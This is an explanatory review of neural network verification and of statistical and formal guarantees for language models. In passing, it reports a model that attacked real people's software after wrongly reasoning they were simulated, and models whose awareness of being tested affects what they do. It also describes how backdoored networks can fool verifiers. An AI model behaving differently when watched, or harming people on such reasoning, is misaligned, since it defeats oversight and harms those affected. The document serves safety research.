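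*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains that most modern verifiers combine splits on ReLUs with bound propagation. A verifier must also use the condition that defines each case. For example, x₁ − x₂ can't be negative on the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, but the ranges of the two inputs only guarantee that it is at least −1. α,β-CROWN applies this condition using a nonnegative multiplier, β. On that branch, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from a quantity can't increase it, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original quantity. If the quantity is x₁ − x₂ itself, setting β to 1 gives the correct bound of 0.

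For a ReLU network this process is complete, because there are only finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. But each split can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially. Verifiers limit this growth by tightening the bounds after every split. They also rely on parallel computing, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

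### Exact solvers

Older methods hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. For mixed-integer programming, we replace the second ReLU in the example with a number r and add a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ x₁ − x₂,  r ≤ a,  r ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a

These conditions force r to equal x₁ − x₂ if a is 1, and 0 if a is 0. The solver then minimizes x₁ + x₂ − r and gets 0. If a can be a fraction, the minimum drops to −0.5, the same bound that linear relaxation gives. Mixed-integer solvers typically start from this easier version and then branch on the switches, so they resemble branch and bound despite the different notation.

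SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, look for a counterexample. In the example, the solver would look for inputs between 0 and 1 that give y < −0.1. It first tries the case where the second ReLU is active, which it rejects because 2x₂ would have to be negative. It rejects the inactive case for a similar reason, so there is no counterexample. In a larger search, the solver records which combination of assumptions caused each contradiction and never tries it again. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, works this way.

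Li and colleagues say that exact methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs. But these methods are still useful on small networks, and α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some of these networks.

### The competition as a controlled comparison

The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earned none. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) got 100, which kept the biggest benchmarks from dominating. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

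| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances. It had also won the previous year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

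SuperSimple, in the last row of the table, is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, but never splits the problem into smaller ones as branch and bound does. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists, although it isn't a clean test of branch and bound because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

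The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see whether it is real. If no tool finds a counterexample, they accept the proof without checking it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. The 1,982 reported proofs are therefore unchecked, and the organisers did find that α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer.

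### Bigger networks are not always harder

The benchmarks differ enormously in the size of the network and in what the tools had to prove about it:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box around variants of a sentence get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten hand-written rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
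| Cut-down vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | The car in the image is about as far away as requested | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

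VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances and only 62% of theirs. A verifier handles multiplication by a fixed weight exactly, so the number of parameters isn't the main difficulty. It loses precision at nonlinear operations, such as ReLUs that might be either active or inactive for the allowed inputs. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change, which probably means that most of the ReLUs stay active or stay inactive for all allowed inputs. Transformers also contain several other kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound with straight lines.

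The number of inputs matters too. The road-image generators are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small regions.

All 36 traffic sign results were counterexamples. No tool in the competition proved a single property of those networks.

The transformer row also shows why unchecked proofs are a problem. ACT, which came tenth overall, got full marks there by reporting a proof for all 200 instances, 77 more than the overall winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and its creators warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

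### How the contestants chose the problems

The teams that enter tools also propose benchmarks, and a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. This is legitimate, since someone has to supply problems that can tell the tools apart. But proposers have good reason to avoid problems too hard for any tool to solve, and some say they made their networks easier to verify.

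For example, the α,β-CROWN team greatly reduced the number of layers and attention heads in the vision transformers and replaced one type of normalisation with a simpler one. The resulting models correctly classify only about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, while ordinary classifiers get well over 95% right. For an object-detection benchmark, the team replaced the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network.

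Some proofs are limited by how little the property covers rather than by the size of the network. One benchmark concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while the robot looks at an object, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or by rotating 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances, but a real robot's camera would move much further between frames.

Selection can also make the benchmarks harder. For the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers, the team left out images that simple linear bounds could already verify. So the 94% is neither an upper nor a lower estimate of the share of useful properties that verifiers can settle in general. One benchmark, the sentence classifiers, supplied almost a third of the instances, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%.

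Progress is also hard to measure from year to year because the benchmarks change. The regular track had 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, and the organisers would like to add some for tracking progress. ACAS Xu is the closest thing to a fixed benchmark. When researchers first verified these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of just under two minutes per instance. Faster hardware must explain part of this, but the improvement is still large.

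A more basic limitation is that most of the properties are local. The result for VGG16 covers 18 combinations of an image and a set of allowed changes. It implies nothing about images outside those sets, such as one of the same object in the rain. VGG16 is also small by current standards. LLaMA2-70B, for which researchers have computed a generalisation bound, is about 500 times the size of VGG16 and a million times the size of the vision transformers.

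### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no earlier version to build on. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software people make by telling an AI what they want, usually without reading the code closely.

It solved 3,108 instances in the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak's group has developed for years. nnenum, which ran without a GPU, came eleventh with 58 incorrect answers.

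This is strong evidence that AI can now do the engineering work of building a competitive verifier, but weaker evidence that AI will soon make much larger networks verifiable. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including interval-style bounds, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes like those in α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe only its fast branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". On the hardest transformer and VGG16 instances, it solved 111 and 16 respectively, slightly fewer than the winner.

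Proof certificates also become more important when verifiers are quick to build. If anyone can produce a new verifier in two months, and perhaps nobody has read all of its code, a regulator can't rely much on its verdicts alone.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, they compute bounds on the network's outputs for small changes to each training image, and penalise the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. This trains the network to be robust in a way that a verifier can confirm.

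Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it locally robust. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a leading method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Change" below is the most that any colour value in a pixel may move, on a scale from 0 to 255.

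| Dataset | Change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

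The wide network had a standard accuracy of 57.74%, and its robustness to a barely visible change of 8 out of 255 was guaranteed on only 34.60% of the test images. Few people would accept accuracy that low in a product in exchange for such a limited guarantee.

A faster verifier wouldn't help much in this case, because the network itself isn't robust enough. Even if the verifier had proved every case that timed out, certified accuracy would have reached only 35.92%. The network classified about another 22% of the images correctly, but for each of them, some small change to the image made it wrong.

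With a change of 2, the time limit matters more. The wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy. If every check that timed out had ended in a proof, its certified accuracy would have been 74.61%, above the normal network's 72.62%, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because better training has limited use if nobody can prove the guarantee with reasonable computing resources. He picked 60 instances for the competition, including 18 that had timed out in this experiment. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

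### Certificates for controllers

Verification has produced much broader guarantees for small networks that control machines. People usually want to know whether the whole system, including the controller, will stay safe for as long as it runs, or settle into a steady state. A certificate function turns this claim about future behavior into an inequality at each state, which a verifier can check over a whole region at once.

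The barrier functions in Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan, which show that a system never enters an unsafe state, are one type. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target state. It is a function V that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and that shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller. Suppose a heating controller removes a fifth of the remaining difference d from the target temperature every minute. We can take V = d², which becomes (0.8d)² = 0.64d² a minute later, so κ is 0.36. After ten minutes V has fallen to about 1% of its original value, and the difference in temperature to about 11%.

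For a learned controller, a suitable V is often hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to act as V. Training doesn't ensure that the inequality holds everywhere, so a verifier checks it. This means nobody has to trust the second network. If the verifier finds a state where the inequality fails, the researchers can add that state to the training data and try again.

Giacobbe and Kroening (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, use the same approach for chip designs. They train a network on random runs of the design, then use an exact solver to check that the network is a valid certificate. Their method beat leading academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs.

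There is a practical complication for controllers. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take a box of states as input, but the region in which V works is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box K and a threshold ρ, and have the verifier show that at least one of these holds for every x in K:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is also in K.

If a state is in K and V is below ρ there, the first condition fails, so the second must hold. The next state is then also in K, and V is even smaller there, so the same argument applies to the step after that. A single check therefore covers every starting state in the region for unlimited time, much like the three-case proof for the thermostat.

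Two benchmarks in the competition were of this type. One concerned the stability of a simulated drone with six state variables, and its network had 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs, and no other tool proved any. The other benchmark tested whether safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables were valid over the entire permitted range of states. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

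These proofs establish far more about a system's behaviour than local robustness proofs do, but the world model can be a weak point. In the drone benchmark, the world model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion.

Such proofs also get much harder to obtain as the number of state variables grows. If we divide each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million boxes, and the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 10³⁰⁷². Verifiers divide the space less crudely than this, but the growth in the number of boxes helps to explain why proofs covering the whole state space exist for simple controllers and not for networks that process images.

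Without a certificate, a verifier can still work out, step by step, which states a system might reach within a limited time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for such tools, with four entrants and 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The tools have to show that, from a narrow range of starting speeds and positions, the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down.

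Even five seconds is hard to verify, because any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to the next. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this problem by treating all the steps, including the physics, as one large network and applying branch and bound to the whole. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they call scalability "the central obstacle" and say the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the networks and physics of real autonomous machines.

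## Guarantees for language models

The largest transformers in the 2026 verification competition had 76,000 parameters, while the language models people use have billions and accept almost any text. So far, proofs about a transformer's behavior on all inputs cover only very small models. For large ones, researchers have had more success with narrower guarantees, for example that a particular answer is correct or that failures are rare among prompts of a stated kind.

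### Understanding a transformer well enough to prove something

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers they had trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

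The model has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so one way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the work by about 80.

Gross and colleagues found that the models use a simple mechanism. In a transformer, attention determines how much weight each input token gets. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most.

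The proof's first shortcut relies on the way attention adds up a term from each number in the input. With the input (50, 20, 30, 10), each number contributes a term to the comparison between the right answer, 50, and any wrong one. If we ignore the order of the numbers, which these models barely use, the total for this input is the average of the totals for (50, 20, 20, 10) and (50, 30, 30, 10). So if the model is right on both of those, it is right on the original input. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for their order by assuming the worst case.

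Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, a number ten below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 of the attention the largest gets, so a proof can group all such small numbers and assume the most harmful one.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
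| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify one matrix, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut makes the proof four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next makes the proof another 16 times shorter but loosens the bound by 25 points. Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off between short proofs and tight bounds across 102 proof strategies. They also found that, for proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the simplified description was closer to what the model really does.

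The last row of the table shows why this is hard to extend to larger models. Any simplification leaves out small, patternless parts of the network, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of the resulting errors. A hundred random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10 because most cancel, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up from layer to layer.

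Anyone could estimate the accuracy of these models to within a fraction of a percentage point by testing 10,000 random inputs. The proven bound of 95.31% is certain, but it leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. Compact proofs would be much more valuable if they could rule out rare failures, which random tests tend to miss.

Later work has extended the method to harder tasks but not to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and on more general group operations. People wrote all these proofs by hand, which the paper calls the key bottleneck. It suggests starting from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as features, with only a few active at once. *Evaluating Explanations*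 (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of how a network works.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a narrower property, but does so for pretrained transformers. Researchers usually identify mechanisms inside a language model by looking at single inputs. A well-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The paper's method proves that such a mechanism persists throughout a bounded neighbourhood of the input. Bounds computed one layer at a time become unmanageable after the first layer, so the method approximates the whole stack of layers at once. The guarantee is local, like local robustness, and covers the model's internal behaviour, not whether its output is acceptable.

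### A proof with every answer

Another approach is to check a model's answers without examining its internals. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that the answer is right.

Their example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a model claims that the largest number that divides both 84 and 30 is 6. It must also supply two whole numbers, such as −1 and 3, for which

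84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The answer must therefore be right, no matter what produced it.

For harder problems, the verifier may ask the model several rounds of random questions. Soundness then means that, for every problem and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts that answer with probability at most s, where s is small (zero in the divisor example). This must hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power who has read the verifier's code.

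Amit and colleagues trained a model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When the training examples consisted of a question, an answer and a proof, the model proved 60.3% of its answers on new pairs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. The best method added intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples. That model gave correct answers for 98.6% of pairs and valid proofs for 96.0%. The verifier would therefore reject 4% of its answers. About a third of those would be wrong, and the rest would be correct but lack a valid proof.

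The 96% is an average and could fall if people asked about different numbers. The verifier would still accept no wrong answers, because its soundness doesn't depend on the questions or on the model's training or size. A model with a hidden backdoor could withhold proofs, but it couldn't get a wrong answer accepted. As Amit and colleagues point out, models that write proofs in Lean also fit their definition, so this kind of guarantee is available for very capable systems.

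Their reinforcement-learning method has become a common way to train large language models, under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". But a chatbot trained this way usually answers users without a proof, and the checks made in training give those users no guarantee.

The main limitation is that somebody must define the correct answer and write a verifier for it. Such a definition exists for a greatest common divisor but not for a fair summary of a contract. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores learned verifiers, which would widen the range of tasks but make soundness harder to establish.

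*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyzes what a learned verifier could guarantee when it checks a model's reasoning. If the problems come from a fixed distribution, the verifier can be sound on most of them, meaning that it accepts no false reasoning about those problems. This would protect a user against a very persuasive model, but not against someone who deliberately picks a problem where the verifier fails.

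### What a clean test record is worth

Most of what people want from a language model has no such verifier, so they have to rely on samples. A statistical guarantee uses trials to bound how often a system fails, with a stated level of confidence.

If a model fails with probability p on each use, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound from a clean record, we find the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

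(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 10,000 trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Testers would need three billion trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion. A single failure in the original 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

Unlike a generalisation bound, this one doesn't depend on the size of the model, and testers can compute it without access to the weights.

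The 95% confidence applies only to one model tested once. A model that fails 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. If a developer runs fresh tests on 14 such models and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is better than even. A standard that accepts statistical guarantees would therefore need to require developers to report failed attempts as well.

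The bound also depends on a judge, often another language model, recognising the failures. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Researchers can bound the judge's error rate too, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* does on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). But if the model under test, its settings or the kind of prompt changes, that guarantee no longer applies, and someone has to label a new sample.

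### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to measure failure rates far below what sampling can detect. Sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost certainly show no failures in either case. They called this problem "low probability estimation" and studied a simple version, estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular token when the input distribution is known exactly.

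Importance sampling is one technique for estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose the behaviour occurs on one input in a million. If we can sample so that those inputs are 1,000 times more common, we will see about one case per thousand samples, and we can correct the estimate by dividing by 1,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores each input by how close the model comes to the behaviour. If a tenth of inputs reach the first score level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for ten levels, the probability of the behaviour is 10⁻¹⁰, though no step requires observing anything rarer than one in ten.

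The 2026 paper also criticises earlier comparisons of such methods. The earlier error measures are undefined when an estimate is zero, and Wu and Hilton's correction for this needs the true probabilities, which nobody has for a new model. Underestimates and overestimates also have different consequences, since an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate wastes an auditor's time.

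These methods give estimates, not upper bounds, and they work best when the model shows some sign of getting close to the behaviour. A backdoor that responds only to an exact password may give no such sign, so every input would score low until someone typed the password. Predicting one unwanted token is also very different from, say, helping someone break into a bank over several hours.

### Certificates for stated prompts

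For a single prompt, a verifier can sometimes do better than sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the verifier can compute the exact probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose it has checked answers with a total probability of 0.9, and the ones that break a rule have a total probability of 0.2. The probability that the model breaks the rule must then be between 0.2 and 0.3.

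*BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds for individual prompts and combines them with sampling, drawing 300 prompts per task from a distribution that pairs ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. In the privacy task, it rigorously certified that the five models tested were unsafe, with at least 42% of the adversarial contexts risky for each model at 95% confidence.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also improves the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. If a model gives no harmful answers in a sample, the standard statistical interval for this probability starts at zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers while keeping the bound valid, which can prove that the true probability is above zero. A safety claim needs an upper bound, however, and finding more harmful answers doesn't lower it.

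When researchers bound how safe a model is, the intervals can be very wide. *Lumos* (2025) presents a framework for certifying language-model systems and includes results for ten requests, each combined with 50 random jailbreaks. The average interval for the probability of a safe response ran from 39% to 90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 52% to 76% for Qwen3-4B. For one request without jailbreaks, Llama's interval ran from 8% to 100%.

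A more ambitious kind of certificate covers every attack of a limited size on a given prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) provides such certificates for attacks that alter a few tokens of a harmful request or add a suffix to it. The defence makes random changes to the prompt, uses another model to clean up the result and checks whether the cleaned-up prompt is recognisably harmful. Such certificates rely on the random changes sometimes erasing everything the attacker did. If the defence detects the original request often enough, it must therefore detect any slightly altered version at some minimum rate.

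This removes the assumption that prompts are random, but it requires a lot of computation. Each prompt took a million samples, and the full set of experiments, with 50 prompts in each configuration, ran for about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. If errors are independent and each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 50 are correct is only about 61%. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

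### When trials don't resemble use

A bound on the failure rate from random trials applies to prompts like those in the trials, but it can be adjusted if the mix of prompts changes by a limited amount. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. For c = 100, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3%, which is weak but still informative.

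Attackers make c enormous. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. No feasible random test would find that prompt. But once somebody discovers it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it on the same unchanged model that day.

The model may also behave differently because it notices the test. Suspicion alone doesn't necessarily invalidate the results, since a model that always suspects a test, even in real use, might behave the same way in both settings.

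The results become misleading if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Santos-Grueiro's bound on that difference, √(2I), then gives no protection. If tests and real use are equally likely and the model always recognises which is which, I is about 0.69 and the bound is greater than 1, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of automated audits for signs that its models' suspicion of being tested affects what they do. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found evidence connecting the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the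 model's behaviour, or even in which direction. That estimate is needed to correct failure rates measured in tests.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of an earlier model, Mythos 5, when the model tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

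Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right. A failure shows that the model can behave badly, whatever it believed at the time, but a clean record from a model that suspected a test is much weaker evidence, and the 3/n rule does not adjust for that suspicion.

Developers can reduce the problem by drawing samples from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment and "deployment simulation" among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Data from real use reflects the prompts people send, until their habits change. But developers can collect it only after deployment begins, so it can't support the initial decision on whether to deploy the model.

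### Assurance for the most advanced models

In 2025, the *Singapore Consensus* judged that quantitative and formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Later evidence gives little reason to revise that judgement. The new certificates for pretrained transformers cover small neighbourhoods of particular inputs, and the statistical ones cover stated sets of prompts. None covers an agent that works for hours on a task its developer never saw. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". They also found that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

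The outlook is better for answers that a program can check, where the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. The *Singapore Consensus* includes related goals in its research agenda, namely proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. These are much closer to ordinary programs than a language model's weights are, and people can specify exactly at least some of what they should do.

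## Experiments in which verified networks fail

Most of the proofs about neural networks described so far treat the network as an exact mathematical function. But computers round their results when they run networks, and the verifier may also round or have bugs. Several research teams have therefore taken networks that passed verification and looked for inputs on which the running network breaks the proved property. They have found many, though nearly always by deliberately trying to cause a failure.

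### How rounding can break a proof

Networks usually compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A single node may add hundreds of products, and each addition can introduce a small rounding error. The order of the additions can also change the result, as in the earlier example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can give 0 or 1.

The effect of a rounding error depends on the margin that was proved. Suppose a thermostat network scores "on" and "off" and chooses the higher score. If a verifier has proved that "on" leads by at least 0.1 for every reading below 17 °C, a rounding error of a millionth is harmless. If the proved lead is only a ten-millionth, the same error can leave the heater off. An attacker can therefore look for inputs where the lead is tiny, or build a network whose rounding errors are large.

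### The first attacks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They dimmed test images until the verifier only just passed them as robust, then searched the permitted changes for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five standard ways of running the network, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. One of the five, which used a fast method that rounds more than the others, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. The others each failed in 8 to 18.

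The dimmed images were chosen to pass verification as narrowly as possible, so the 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but for none of the dimmed ones. Its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin, but that margin disappeared when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights. They built a network that CROWN passed and that failed on all five implementations.

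A year later, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding inside the verifier itself in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks with a backdoor, meaning that a hidden trigger in the input changes the answer, and a complete verifier still reported them as robust. The weakness was in the verifier's optimisation solver, and sound verifiers that use bound propagation don't have it.

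### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that even a verifier with careful arithmetic can be wrong about a deployed network. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on the machines that run it, whatever order those machines add numbers in.

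They prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness. The sum above shows why. To be safe, an interval method rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up at every step. If the verifier subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1, nothing needs rounding, and its interval contains only 1. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer that adds the 1 first gets 0. If the verifier had also added the 1 first, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained both results. Interval bounds therefore cover the running network if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and at the same precision, but otherwise they may not.

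Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network classifies normally in most environments and swaps its classes in a chosen one. Because the environment triggers the swap, testing every possible image on a machine without that environment would reveal nothing unusual. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, and they say the attack provably misleads every sound verifier they know of.

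They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a node may add hundreds, so a verifier can't try each order. It needs a bound that covers all of them.

### Ordinary networks and sabotaged ones

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides such a bound and the best evidence so far on how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray started with a certifier that has its own correctness proof and computes with exact fractions, so rounding or bugs in the certifier's own calculation could not explain a failure.

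The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead can change as the input changes. It certifies an input if

lead > L × ε

where ε is the largest change allowed. If "on" leads by 2 points and the lead can change by at most 5 points per degree, then a reading can move by 0.3 degrees and "on" will still lead by at least 0.5.

Murray tested three image classifiers trained for robustness in the normal way. Starting from artificially chosen images, Murray easily found cases where the certifier was wrong, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3, the certifier approved more than 20,000 test images in total. Murray searched around each one for another ordinary digital image that the network classified differently, and found none. The search can miss failures, but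 the result suggests that rounding rarely breaks these certificates in ordinary use.

Murray then changed the weights so that the networks contained large numbers that cancel out in exact arithmetic but whose rounding errors do not. For the digit classifier, rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while accuracy on test images barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On the other two networks, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the total.

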